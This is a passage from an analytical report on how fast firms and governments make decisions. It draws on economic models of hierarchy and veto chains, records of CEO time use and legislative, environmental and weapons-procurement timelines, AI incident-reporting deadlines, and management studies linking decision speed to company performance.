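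In a 1996 version of the paper, Van Zandt and Radner also point out that reading a subordinate's summary takes time that a manager could spend on newer information. When conditions change very fast, a manager may do better with today's newspaper than with a summary of the past five days' news. In their extreme case, one person should make each decision alone even if helpers are free.

#### Delegation

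Delegation lets part of an organization act on newer information than headquarters has. Van Zandt's 1994 paper models a central office that needs 4 + log₂ n periods to divide a resource among n shops. Combining the shops' data takes log₂ n periods, and calculating and issuing the allocations takes the other four.

In a company with 1,024 shops, a central office that decides everything uses data 14 periods old. Suppose the company instead has 32 divisions with 32 shops each. Headquarters divides the resource among the divisions, and each division divides its share among its own shops. A division's data are nine periods old because it combines data from far fewer shops, but headquarters' data are 18 periods old because they pass through two offices. The extra offices add about 4% to the total number of calculations. Delegation therefore speeds up local decisions but slows down those that affect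 the whole company, so it helps when most shocks are local and does harm when a threat calls for a response from the top.

#### Firm size

Economists had long suspected that managers' limits keep firms from growing indefinitely. Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that hiring more managers could not solve the problem, because coordination means comparing every decision with all the others, and one person has to do that. Van Zandt and Radner reach a similar result without assuming that one person does all the work. In their model, even when many people share the work, a larger firm has more information to combine, which takes longer, so it acts on older information.

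*Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002), a preliminary paper, derives an explicit limit on firm size. As a firm grows, its headquarters works with older data, so its decisions are worth less per shop, while the wages it pays per shop stay the same. Beyond some size, headquarters costs more than it contributes, and the firm would be better off splitting up. If information loses a fifth of its value each period, and processing one shop's data costs half of what perfectly fresh data would be worth, the formula caps the firm at about 22 shops. If information loses only a tenth of its value each period instead, the cap is about 720.

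If managers worked twice as fast at the same cost per task, the cap would rise from 22 shops to about 500. Van Zandt concludes that faster processing leads to larger and more centralized firms. But he adds that when every firm processes information faster, each firm's surroundings also change faster, which has the opposite effect. If the surroundings also changed twice as fast, the cap would return to 22. This agrees with Arbital's view that relative speed is what counts, and it implies that a firm with much faster AI than its rivals could grow to a size they couldn't manage.

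Delay does not always limit the size of a firm. In Van Zandt's model, if managers' time is free, adding a headquarters above two identical firms always adds a little value, however old its data, so firm size has no limit. Van Zandt and Radner describe markets that all follow one common trend, apart from random noise. A large firm can then forecast the trend from the same few observations a small firm would use, and spread the cost over more sales. Delay limits firms most when each part of the business produces different new information and someone at the centre needs all of it.

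### Chains of vetoes

The models so far treat delay as purely harmful, but organizations often accept it to avoid mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging fallible evaluators. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. If each evaluator independently approves a given project with probability p, a two-person hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a two-person polyarchy with probability 2p − p².

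Each added veto stops more projects, both good and bad. In the table, an evaluator is assumed to approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 30% |
| Two, both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Five, all must approve | 33% | 0.2% |
| Two, either can approve | 96% | 51% |
| Five, a majority must approve | 94% | 16% |

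The value of adding another veto falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If good and bad projects are equally common, adding a second evaluator with a veto is worthwhile as long as a bad project loses at least three quarters of what a good one earns. Adding a fifth evaluator to a chain of four is worthwhile only if a bad project loses more than 14 times what a good one earns. Long chains therefore make sense for nuclear plants but much less for advertising campaigns. Garicano and Prat use the theory to explain why established firms are often poor at innovation. These firms have reputations to protect, so they put new products through many approvals and lose good ideas.

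A chain of five also takes 50 working hours if its members are as busy as the approvers described earlier. A committee could avoid most of that one-after-another waiting by meeting once. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, weighing the gains from more evaluation against its cost. In the table, a majority of five does better than a single evaluator on both good and bad projects, but it takes five people's time and they must all be free at once.

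These percentages depend on the evaluators making independent mistakes. Five managers who read the same misleading summary may all approve a bad project, in which case the chain adds delay but almost no protection. The same would be true of five copies of one AI model that share a blind spot. AI reviewers could remove most of the delay from a chain of vetoes, but the chain would protect the organization only to the extent that the reviewers made different mistakes.

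### What the models leave out

These models assume that everyone wants the same thing. In a survey of this research, Dewatripont and Bolton (1995) consider an organization with limited time and costly communication but no incentive problems. Garicano and Prat describe two lines of work in the economics of organizations. One studies how to motivate people whose goals differ, and the other, which is less developed, studies how to coordinate people who can process only so much information. More recent work tries to combine the two.

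The omission matters because some delays are not caused by workload, and faster AI would not shorten them. An official who fears blame may hold on to a file that would take ten minutes to read, and a department that opposes a plan may ask for another study. Delay also depends on trust. Radner's 500 managers finish in eleven steps because each accepts a colleague's subtotal without checking it. If the person at the top insisted on rereading all the reports, the delay would return to at least 1,000 steps. Rereading everything that an AI had summarized would bring back the delay in the same way.

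In Radner's model, managers add numbers, and the total is the same however they divide the work. Legal advice and military intelligence are harder to combine, because two accurate summaries can leave out details that matter when put together. Van Zandt and Radner defend the numbers as a stand-in for long reports that people find hard to read and check. That defense supports the general claim that combining information takes time, but not any specific estimate of the delay in days.

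The formulas require inputs that must be measured separately. An approver who is busy 80% of the time returns a one-hour request in five hours, while one who is busy 95% of the time takes 20, and few managers could say which figure applies to them. An analyst who knows only that a decision took 50 hours cannot tell whether it passed through five overworked approvers or was held by one who was waiting for an election.

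Van Zandt and Radner acknowledged in 1999 that there was little empirical research on their question beyond case studies, and the findings they cite do not settle it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 1994 that information technology was associated with smaller firms, although one would expect faster managers to make larger firms possible. Van Zandt and Radner suggest that the technology also made competitors faster, which could reverse the effect. This explanation is plausible, but it lets the theory account for both larger and smaller firms, so testing the theory requires separate measurements of how fast managers work and how fast their surroundings change. For a single decision, the most useful data would be records of when each person received a file, began work on it and passed it on.

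## Records of how long firms and governments take to decide

Few organizations record when each person received a file, began work on it and passed it on, so researchers have to rely on less direct evidence. Diaries and calendars show how managers spend their hours but do not track individual decisions. Official statistics show when work on a law or a permit started and finished, but usually not what happened in between.

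### How chief executives spend their time

In *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria (2018) tracked 27 CEOs day and night for 13 weeks each, collecting about 60,000 hours of data. Each CEO's assistant recorded the CEO's activities in 15-minute blocks. The CEOs had all attended a Harvard workshop for new CEOs, and their companies' revenue averaged $13.1 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How CEOs manage time*.

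In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) studied many more people for a shorter time. They drew manufacturing firms at random from a commercial database covering Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 17% of the eligible firms agreed to take part, giving a sample of 1,114 CEOs. For one week, researchers telephoned each CEO or an assistant every morning to ask about the day's plans and every evening to ask what had happened.

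| | Porter and Nohria | Bandiera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CEOs | 27 | 1,114 |
| Time recorded for each | 13 weeks | 1 week |
| Company size | Average revenue of $13.1 billion | Median sales of $35 million |
| Working time | 9.7 hours per weekday, plus weekend work | About 50 hours a week |
| Time with other people | 72% in meetings | 70%, including calls and email |
| Time on unexpected matters | 36% reacting to issues | 4% on emergencies |

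In both studies, CEOs spent about 70% of their working time dealing with other people. Associations Now (2018) reports that those in the smaller study had 37 meetings a week and that most of their chances to work alone lasted an hour or less. According to BloombergQuint, they spent 55% of their meeting time with senior executives of their own companies and only 3% with customers.

These schedules leave little time for reading. If meetings take 72% of a 9.7-hour day, about 2.7 hours remain, enough to read four 10,000-word reports at the average reading speed. But CEO Update reports that electronic communication took 24% of the CEOs' working time, so most of those hours probably went to email.

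Porter and Nohria found that CEOs spent 36% of their time reacting to issues inside and outside the company, according to Fortune (2018), while Bandiera and colleagues found that only 4% of CEOs' time went to emergencies. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since a complaint from a large customer is an issue but rarely an emergency. CEOs in the larger study, by Bandiera and colleagues, cancelled just under 10% of their planned activities, so a new matter that is not an emergency probably has to wait for a gap in the calendar.

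The diaries record the CEO's time, not the progress of a request, so they cannot show how long a request waits. The larger study also left out activities of 15 minutes or less, so it would miss a decision made in a two-minute phone call. Porter and Nohria argue that CEOs need meetings to give direction, win support and gather the information for good decisions, so not all meeting time is delay.

Bandiera and colleagues found that some CEOs spent much of their time in meetings that brought together several senior people and departments. Firms that hired such a CEO became more productive, but only after about three years.

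### Meetings and messages

Office software automatically records meetings and messages for millions of employees. Microsoft's *Breaking Down the Infinite Workday* (2025), which uses aggregated data from the company's own programs, reports that the average worker receives 117 emails and 153 chat messages a day. At half a minute each, these would take two and a quarter hours. Microsoft also found that 57% of meetings were calls without a calendar invitation. Many conversations therefore happen without anyone waiting for a free slot, although a quick call between two colleagues counts the same here as a board meeting. Microsoft sells AI tools meant to reduce this load, so it had an interest in showing that the load is heavy.

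The number of meetings is a poor guide to the time they take. *Collaborating During Coronavirus* (DeFilippis, Impink and colleagues, 2020) compared email and calendar records for 3.1 million people in 16 cities before and after the first pandemic lockdowns. People attended about 13% more meetings, but the meetings were 20% shorter, and total meeting time fell by about 12%. The working day, measured from the first email or meeting to the last, grew by 48.5 minutes. These records show when people met and emailed, but not whether they made any decisions.

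### Time worked and time waiting

To find out how much of a delay is waiting, someone has to follow a single item through the organization. In *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), Michael Hammer and James Champy describe the case of IBM Credit, which lent money to customers buying IBM computers. Each loan request passed through several departments, which checked the customer's credit, adjusted the terms, set an interest rate and wrote the offer. This took six days on average. Two managers then walked a request from office to office and asked each person to deal with it at once. The work took 90 minutes, about 3% of six eight-hour days.

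IBM Credit then gave each request to one generalist with supporting software, and the average time fell to four hours. Doubling the original specialists' speed would have saved only 45 minutes per request, unless it also shortened the queues on their desks.

Hammer's 1990 article *Reengineering Work* gives an even more extreme figure. One insurer estimated that an application spent 22 days in the company and that people worked on it for 17 minutes of that time. Hammer and Champy were consultants who promoted this kind of redesign and had reason to pick striking examples, so these cases show that work can be a tiny part of the total time, but not what is typical.

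### Laws in the European Union

The European Union makes most of its laws through the "ordinary legislative procedure" (OLP). The European Commission proposes a text, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the same version. Between 2019 and 2024, the procedure took an average of 17 months for laws agreed at first reading and 39 months for those that went to a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). The Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 86% of proposals passed at first reading.

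Negotiators from the three institutions settle most disagreements in closed meetings known as trilogues. They held 973 of these during the five years. Of 415 legislative files, 118 needed no trilogue, which leaves roughly three meetings in 17 months for each of the others. Between meetings, committees draft amendments, governments consult their ministries, and translators produce the text in 24 languages. The statistics don't record how long this work takes, so they can't be used to work out how much of the 17 months was spent waiting.

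The deliberate delay is easier to measure. The EU treaties give national parliaments eight weeks to examine a proposal before the Council can act on it. Eight weeks is about a ninth of 17 months, and European Parliament committees can start work during that time.

The same institutions can move much faster. The European Parliament reported that it passed health measures quickly during the pandemic by using urgent and simplified procedures. One early measure redirected EU investment funds to the crisis. The Commission proposed it on 13 March 2020, and it became law on 30 March, 17 days later, which is about a thirtieth of the usual 17 months. The people involved saved time by agreeing on the aim and skipping steps, not by working faster than other people. One of those steps was the eight-week wait, which the treaties allow them to skip in urgent cases.

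### Environmental reviews in the United States

US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The longest kind of study is an environmental impact statement. An agency announces that it will prepare one, publishes a draft for comment, publishes a final version and then issues its decision. For statements finished in 2024, the median time from announcement to final version was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

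The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, counted 1,903 environmental impact statements over 15 years. Agencies finished 118 of them within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. About 99% of federal environmental analyses use shorter procedures instead.

The Council could not say how much of the 2.2 years was work, because agencies had not consistently recorded when they paused a review. They paused reviews for widely varying reasons, such as an applicant changing the project, Congress failing to act, or a local community objecting.

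In the last stage, regulations required agencies to wait at least 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but the median gap was 2.8 months. The legal wait therefore accounted for only about a third of a typical gap. The analysis was already complete, so faster analysis could not have shortened the rest. The Council on Environmental Quality attributes the extra time to factors other than its own rules but does not identify them.

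In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for finishing an environmental impact statement, which agencies can extend. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its binding regulations in April 2025. Since July 2025, applicants have been able to pay 125% of the cost of a statement to get it within a year.

### Major weapons programmes

Developing a new weapon is the slowest of the three processes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined 75 major programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The expected time from the start of a programme to the first usable version averaged just over 12 years, compared with 10 years in an earlier GAO count. The true average is probably above 12 years, because GAO had to leave out six programmes that had no new delivery date, most of them after long delays. The 43 programmes that had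 already delivered a usable version took 11 years on average.

Much of this time goes to engineering, including rework. Programme officials told GAO that immature technology, faulty software and poor test results had caused delays. The US Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion developing a new control system for GPS satellites before its head of acquisition recommended cancelling it.

Programmes also spend time preparing paperwork for milestones, the formal decision points they must pass. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) found that programmes preparing for one milestone spent more than two years, on average, meeting up to 49 requirements for information about matters such as cost, testing and corrosion. Each requirement took about a year, half for writing and half for review.

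The writing took 5,600 staff days in total, or about 114 for each requirement. That is roughly full-time work for one person over six months, which contain about 125 working days. Nobody had comparable figures for the review stage, because programme offices could not see how long officials above them spent on each document.

Reviewers mostly worked one after another, at up to eight levels of the organization. An Air Force acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying a weapon, could pass through 56 offices, some of them more than once. Each level could raise new questions. One Navy engineering plan grew from 100 pages to 243 as staff asked for additions, even though the senior official responsible had said he wanted limited, specific information. Programmes could ask for exemptions, but one programme to upgrade the F-22 fighter requested 17 waivers and got two.

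The law requires some of this checking. A senior official must certify that a weapon's technology has worked in a realistic setting before full development begins. Programmes prepare most of the paperwork alongside their engineering, so removing it would speed up delivery only where engineers were waiting for approval, and would not take the full two years off the total. It would also free staff for other work.

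### Errors in official records

Even the dates in official records can be wrong. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* looked at how the Pentagon approved descriptions of what new weapons should be able to do. None of the programmes GAO sampled met the 103-day limit for reviews set in guidance, but GAO could not establish how long the reviews had really taken.

The Pentagon's database listed one programme's review as more than nine times as long as the programme's own records showed. Staff explained that when someone opened an approved document, the system replaced the approval date with the date it was opened. The database also showed a review of about 800 days for an Army programme that had withdrawn from the review process. The Pentagon has since abolished that process, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*. Without reliable dates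 for the old process, it will be hard to tell whether its replacement is faster.

### An emergency central bank decision

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, normally sets interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread and stock markets fell, it cut its main rate twice outside that schedule, by half a percentage point on 3 March and by a full point on Sunday 15 March, two days before a scheduled meeting.

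Several things made this speed possible. Congress had given the Federal Reserve the power to set rates long before, so nobody outside the bank had to agree. A committee of about a dozen people makes the decision, and its staff follow the economy all the time. The committee mainly sets one number, which it can change at its next meeting, while a government cannot easily undo a dam or an aircraft carrier.

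Most of the consultation and consent that take years in the other processes had happened in advance. The Federal Reserve could act fast because, like the employee who stops a shoplifter, it already had the authority. Its speed is little evidence of how quickly a government could respond to a threat that no agency yet has legal powers to address. A quick decision can also take effect slowly. For example, a cut in interest rates can take many months to affect prices and jobs.

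### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Some laws limit how long a company can wait before telling the government about a problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so they exclude the time it takes to notice it.

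The reporting deadlines do not include the time the government takes to respond. If a report arrives on the last permitted day and officials need a week to decide what to do about it, the total time from discovery to decision is 22 days under California's 15-day deadline and 10 days under New York's 3-day deadline. If officials need six months, the shorter deadline cuts the total by only about 6%. A shorter deadline therefore matters most where an agency already has the staff and the legal power to act.

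With a three-day deadline, a developer may have to report an incident before knowing what caused it or how serious it was, and officials may receive reports that later prove mistaken. A fifteen-day deadline allows a fuller investigation, but a fast-moving problem could spread in that time.

### The case for deliberate delay

Durations can show where delay occurs, but not whether reducing it would improve results. The median time for an environmental review fell from 3.6 years to 2.2, but the dates alone do not show whether agencies cut out idle time, analysed projects less carefully or handled simpler projects.

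Some delays exist so that people outside an organization can take part in its decisions. The eight weeks for national parliaments let them object that a matter should be decided nationally. A comment period on a planned road lets residents point out a flood risk that the engineers missed. AI could summarize thousands of comments in minutes, but residents would still need time to hear about the plan, discuss it and agree on what to say. People may also be more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they had a real chance to oppose it.

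Delay can also give reviewers time to find mistakes. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, reported that US agencies that spent longer on environmental reviews tended to win more of the resulting lawsuits. The Forest Service, which completes its reviews quickly, was 1.4 times as likely to be sued as other agencies. A lawsuit can add more delay than a hurried review saves. But these findings are only correlations, and the Forest Service might be sued often however long its reviews took, because it decides on logging and other disputed uses of public land.

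The Pentagon's attempts to buy weapons faster provide more direct evidence. The Pentagon has a route for programmes that are supposed to finish within five years. In its 2026 assessment, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they entered. Some programmes on the route ended without producing anything that troops could use. GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. Checking that technologies are mature can therefore help a programme finish sooner, even if the check delays its start.

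This argument does not justify every check. GAO's 2015 report accepted that major weapons need oversight, because they are expensive and because managers and contractors have reasons to be too optimistic. The Pentagon's first acquisition policy, issued in 1971, was seven pages long. The report found that many of the requirements added since then responded to real failings in cost estimates, design reviews and other areas. Yet costs and schedules had not improved significantly as oversight increased.

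The programme managers GAO surveyed thought reviews added high value to only 10% of their documents. But managers may undervalue checks on their own work, and some senior officials said staff reviews helped ensure that documents were complete before they reached the top level. Counting the mistakes that reviewers caught at each level and estimating what those mistakes would have cost would give better evidence.

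## Surveys and case comparisons of decision speed and company performance

Companies of similar size in the same industry can take very different amounts of time to make similar decisions. Since the 1980s, management researchers have used these differences to study whether companies that decide quickly perform better. They began with detailed comparisons of a few firms, moved on to surveys of hundreds of executives, and have since pooled the results of more than a hundred studies.

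### Eight microcomputer firms

In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) compared eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. She studied them in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition in the industry were changing fast. Her team interviewed every top executive at each firm, usually for 90 minutes to two hours, about one or two major decisions.

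The interviewers asked executives for events rather than opinions, such as when an issue first came up and what the executive did next. Eisenhardt combined the accounts into a timeline to date each decision. She measured from the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting or looking for information, to the point when the team committed itself to act. The executives usually agreed on both dates. Her measure is close to decision latency, but it leaves out the time before anyone did anything about the problem.

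The table uses Eisenhardt's invented names for the firms.

| Firm | Decision | Months taken | Alternatives considered | Operations meetings a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | Whether to change strategy | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Triumph | Next product | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Forefront | Whether to develop a new product | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Zap | Whether to form an alliance | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Promise | Whether to change strategy | 4 | 3 | 2 |
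| Omicron | What the new strategy should be | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Neutron | Whether to form an alliance | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Alpha | Whether to develop a new product | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Presidential | Whether to develop a new product | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The decisions at the first four firms took 2.4 months on average, and those at the other four took 12. (Eisenhardt's text gives 2.8 and 14 months, which is also a fivefold gap.)

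Eisenhardt found that fast teams used more information and considered more options than slow ones, contrary to what many researchers at the time thought. The fast teams followed more figures on orders, cash, stock and engineering progress, often daily or weekly, so they already knew the state of the business when a decision came up. Slow teams relied more on planning. Omicron's executives, for example, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

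The fast teams also considered more alternatives, but they compared them side by side and analysed each one quickly. Zap needed cash, so it negotiated with several possible partners while pursuing bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering. When its preferred partner withdrew, it soon made a deal with another. Presidential spent nine months on a single option, and when that collapsed, it needed another five months to find a new one.

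Disagreement was as common in fast teams as in slow ones, but when fast teams tried and failed to reach consensus, the chief executive decided, often together with the head of the department most affected. Presidential waited for everyone to agree, which one of its vice presidents said "essentially gave everyone veto power". It reached a decision only after several opponents had left the company. Giving one person all the power did not guarantee speed either. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product for most of a year, and then the rest of the team rejected it.

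Omicron took 18 months to decide to change its strategy and choose a new one. Triumph settled its strategy, chose a product and rewrote its budget in six weeks. Executives at both firms had ordinary human limits, so human speed cannot explain why Omicron took 13 times as long. Human speed may set a minimum time for such a decision, but Omicron took far longer than that. Faster analysis could have shortened the six months Omicron spent on a forecast, but probably not its wait for consensus, which ended only when the main opponent left.

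Sales rose at all four fast firms in the year after the study. Among the slow firms, Neutron went bankrupt, Presidential's sales fell by 30% and Alpha's stagnated. Omicron replaced its chief executive with someone its managers described as quicker, and its sales then rose by 50%. Eisenhardt called this evidence "tenuous", because performance depends on many other things. In her figures for 1984, sales were already rising at all four fast firms and at none of the slow ones, so success may have made decisions easier.

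### Surveys of executives

In 1991 Judge and Miller tested some of these findings in more than one kind of market. Firms that considered many alternatives at the same time decided faster in all of these markets. But fast decisions went with better performance only in "high-velocity" markets, where demand, competition and technology change quickly. The models of delay predict the same pattern, because old information does more harm when conditions change faster.

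According to *Pull the Plug or Take the Plunge* (Bakker and Shepherd, 2017), Judge and Miller asked each respondent about the most significant strategic decision of the previous two years. But one decision can give a misleading impression of how fast a firm decides. Bakker and Shepherd studied 3,269 mineral exploration ventures in Australia and found that the same firm could be quick at some decisions and slow at others. Firms that concentrated on early exploration were quicker than others to abandon ventures at an early stage, but slower to abandon them later and slower to move them forward at every stage. Bakker and Shepherd suggest that experience and standard procedures speed up only the kinds of decision a firm makes often.

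In *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making*, Wally and Baum (1994) found that chief executives in 151 firms decided faster if they had higher cognitive ability, relied more on intuition, tolerated more risk and were more inclined to act. Decisions were slower in firms with more formal rules and faster in centralized ones. Eisenhardt, by contrast, found that autocrats were sometimes fast and sometimes slow. Both findings may be right, because a chief executive who decides alone saves time on meetings but can also become the person everyone waits for.

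Baum and Wally later collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 for *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (2003). Firms whose chief executives decided quickly had higher growth and profits later in the period. This is stronger evidence than a survey at one point in time, because the fast decisions came before the growth and profits.

*Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Baum and Wally measured decision speed with hypothetical choices. This makes comparisons between executives fairer, because real decisions differ in difficulty. But a chief executive working through a case on paper does not have to wait for a lawyer's opinion or the next board meeting, so the method is a better measure of how fast a person decides than of how fast a company does.

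Later surveys found similar links in other settings. *Polychronicity in top management teams* (Souitaris and Maestro, 2010) found that new technology companies performed better financially when their top managers preferred switching between unfinished tasks to finishing one at a time, partly because these managers made faster and more thorough decisions. *Strategic Decision Speed and International Performance* (Adomako, Frimpong and colleagues) surveyed 212 small and medium-sized firms in Ghana that did business abroad. Firms that decided faster did better in foreign markets, especially if they faced strong competition at home or had resources they could easily put to new uses.

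### Pooled results from 127 studies

*Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 239 results from 127 earlier studies. It separates decision speed from implementation speed (how fast a firm carries out its decisions) and response speed (how fast it responds to a competitor's move). On average, greater speed of each kind was associated with better performance, but not strongly.

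A correlation measures how closely two things vary together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. For decision speed, 0.21 × 0.21 is 0.044, so differences in speed account for about 4% of the variation in performance. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that a firm in the faster half is also in the better-performing half, assuming that speed and performance both follow bell curves. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%.

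| Type of speed | Correlation with performance | Share of variation | Chance that a faster firm is a better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.21 | 4.4% | 57% |
| Implementation | 0.22 | 4.8% | 57% |
| Response | 0.10 | 1.0% | 53% |

A link of this size can still be useful to a company. Products, prices, staff, luck and the economy all affect profits, so no single management habit is likely to explain much of the variation. But on these figures, about 43% of the slower half of companies are in the better-performing half, which doesn't support the idea that speed decides most contests between companies.

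The weakest result is for response speed, the kind of speed that matters most for whether others can react in time. Some competitors' moves need no response, and a firm that waits can learn from a pioneer's mistakes. Other moves are worth responding to quickly. *Organizational speed as a dynamic capability* (Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which firms that responded quickly stopped rivals from putting up barriers that would have been hard to overcome later. The average effect across both kinds of case would be small even if a quick response sometimes saved a company.

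Kolev and colleagues found that the effects of all three kinds of speed varied with firms' circumstances and with the methods researchers used. The 2019 review by Dykes and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the meta-analysis, describes several such differences. In one study of mergers, firms that combined their operations faster did no better. Firms that formed new alliances quickly were less profitable, although the harm was smaller if they formed them at regular intervals. The effect of rapid expansion abroad depended on how many spare resources a firm had for absorbing mistakes.

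The influence of research methods is more worrying, because how researchers asked their questions could account for part of the average. *Consequences of new product development speed*, a separate meta-analysis, found the same problem. Companies that developed products faster generally had more success with them, but the link shrank or disappeared under some study designs.

### The speed trap and start-up closures

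*The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002) is based on 19 months of observation inside an Internet start-up. Perlow and colleagues concluded that a company's need for fast action can come from its own past emphasis on speed, as well as from the market, which is the usual explanation. For example, a firm might release software before testing it properly, receive complaints, and rush out a repair that causes new faults, until every decision is urgent.

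The start-up eventually went bankrupt, according to Shepherd and colleagues' *Deciding Fast*. A single case cannot show how common the trap is, or that haste caused the bankruptcy. It does suggest that firms may partly create some of the fast-changing environments found in surveys. The trap also shows that a shorter decision loop helps only if people use what they learned in the last round.

Forbes (2005), in *Managerial determinants of decision speed in new ventures*, surveyed 98 Internet start-ups. Older founders and those who had started companies before decided faster, so speed was not simply a sign of inexperience. Firms that decided faster were more likely to close, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. Some quick deciders may also have sensibly given up on a bad business sooner.

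### Whether fast decisions are worse

In laboratory experiments, people under time pressure often make worse decisions. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) points out that researchers have rarely studied this effect among managers. The laboratory findings may not apply directly to them, because a manager who decides in a week instead of a month may be better prepared rather than more hurried.

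Shepherd and colleagues tested whether fast decisions were worse in 117 British firms with 50 to 489 employees. Each firm chose a recent strategic decision, such as a product launch, a merger or a reorganization. One senior executive rated how quickly the top team had made it, both in general and compared with rivals, on a seven-point scale. Another executive rated how well it had turned out, which made it less likely that one person's good mood about the company would raise both scores.

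Across all the firms, fast decisions were not clearly better or worse. The result depended on the combination of how unpredictably the market changed and how much room it gave firms to grow and recover from mistakes.

| Market | Quality of faster decisions |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable, with plentiful opportunities | Better |
| Unpredictable and hostile | Worse |
| Predictable, with plentiful opportunities | No statistically significant difference |
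| Predictable and hostile | No statistically significant difference |

Shepherd and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that a firm with plentiful opportunities can correct a bad choice, and its rivals are too busy with their own opportunities to copy a good one. In a hostile market, a single mistake may ruin a firm, and competitors soon imitate anything that works. Executives there also tend to be anxious, which makes them more likely to make snap judgements.

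The Ghanaian survey seems to show the opposite, since speed helped more where competition was stronger. But Adomako and colleagues looked at competition in the home market and performance abroad, while the British study looked at the quality of single decisions in markets that managers rated as dangerous. A firm under pressure at home may gain a lot by moving quickly into a foreign market where it has room to grow.

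For *Fast and high-quality decision-making*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues examined 117 strategic decisions and interviewed six top managers. Decisions were both faster and better when members of the top team worked closely together, shared information freely and decided jointly. They attribute this to people spending less time on briefing and office politics when they already know what their colleagues know. This agrees with Eisenhardt's account of executives who talked constantly and avoided memos.

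### Whether speed causes better performance

Most of these researchers relied on executives to report their own firms' speed. Executives may remember decisions as quick and confident if their company succeeded, and as slow if it failed. If the same person reports both speed and performance, this bias can produce a correlation even where speed made no difference. Random memory errors would instead make a real effect look smaller.

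Dates from public records measure decision speed much better than an executive's memory does. John Busenbark and colleagues counted the days between a new chief executive's appointment and the firm's first large strategic move, using appointments from 2005 to 2019. Roddel (2026), in *Rushing a major strategy announcement can be a mistake for new CEOs*, reports that most took more than 200 days. When an insider took over a healthy company, financial analysts reacted more favorably the sooner the move came. When the company was in trouble or the new chief executive came from outside, analysts preferred some delay, but only up to about 35 days on average. However, analysts' opinions are not a measure of the company's later results.

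Good performance could also cause fast decisions, because successful firms can pay for good staff and systems. A profitable firm can also risk acting before it is sure, while one that is short of money may have to argue over every expense. Baum and Wally reduced this concern by measuring performance after speed, but did not remove it, because a firm that was doing well in 1996 was probably more likely than others to do well in 2000.

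Good management could cause both fast decisions and company success. Wally and Baum found that more capable chief executives decided faster, and they presumably also choose better products and hire better people. Close teamwork, which was associated with both speed and quality in the British research, could be another common cause. If such common causes explain most of the correlation, a firm that simply ordered its managers to decide in half the time would gain little and might do harm.

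Surveys can also miss firms that failed because they decided too fast. Suppose half of all fast firms earn $10 million and the other half lose $6 million and close, while every slow firm earns $4 million. A researcher who surveys only the survivors will find that fast firms earn two and a half times as much as slow ones. But when the closed firms are included, the average fast firm earns $2 million, half as much as a slow one. Forbes's start-ups suggest this could happen, at least among young companies. Studies that follow firms from the start, including those that fail, would avoid the error.

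More statistical controls would not fully solve these problems, because researchers cannot measure everything that makes a firm both quick and successful. Cases in which delay changed for reasons outside a firm's control give better evidence of cause. Based on the surveys alone, it is plausible that speed modestly helps firms in fast-changing markets, especially since several studies using different methods found a benefit. The size of that benefit is much less certain, and the correlation of 0.21 could be too high or too low.

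### Why the results do not extend to a fiftyfold difference

The correlation of 0.21 gives a naive estimate of what a company would gain from AI that made its decisions 50 times faster. If each doubling of decision speed equals one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, then deciding 50 times faster is an increase of about 5.6 standard deviations. If the relationship stayed a straight line, the company's expected performance would be 5.6 × 0.21, or about 1.2 standard deviations above average, ahead of roughly 88% of other companies.

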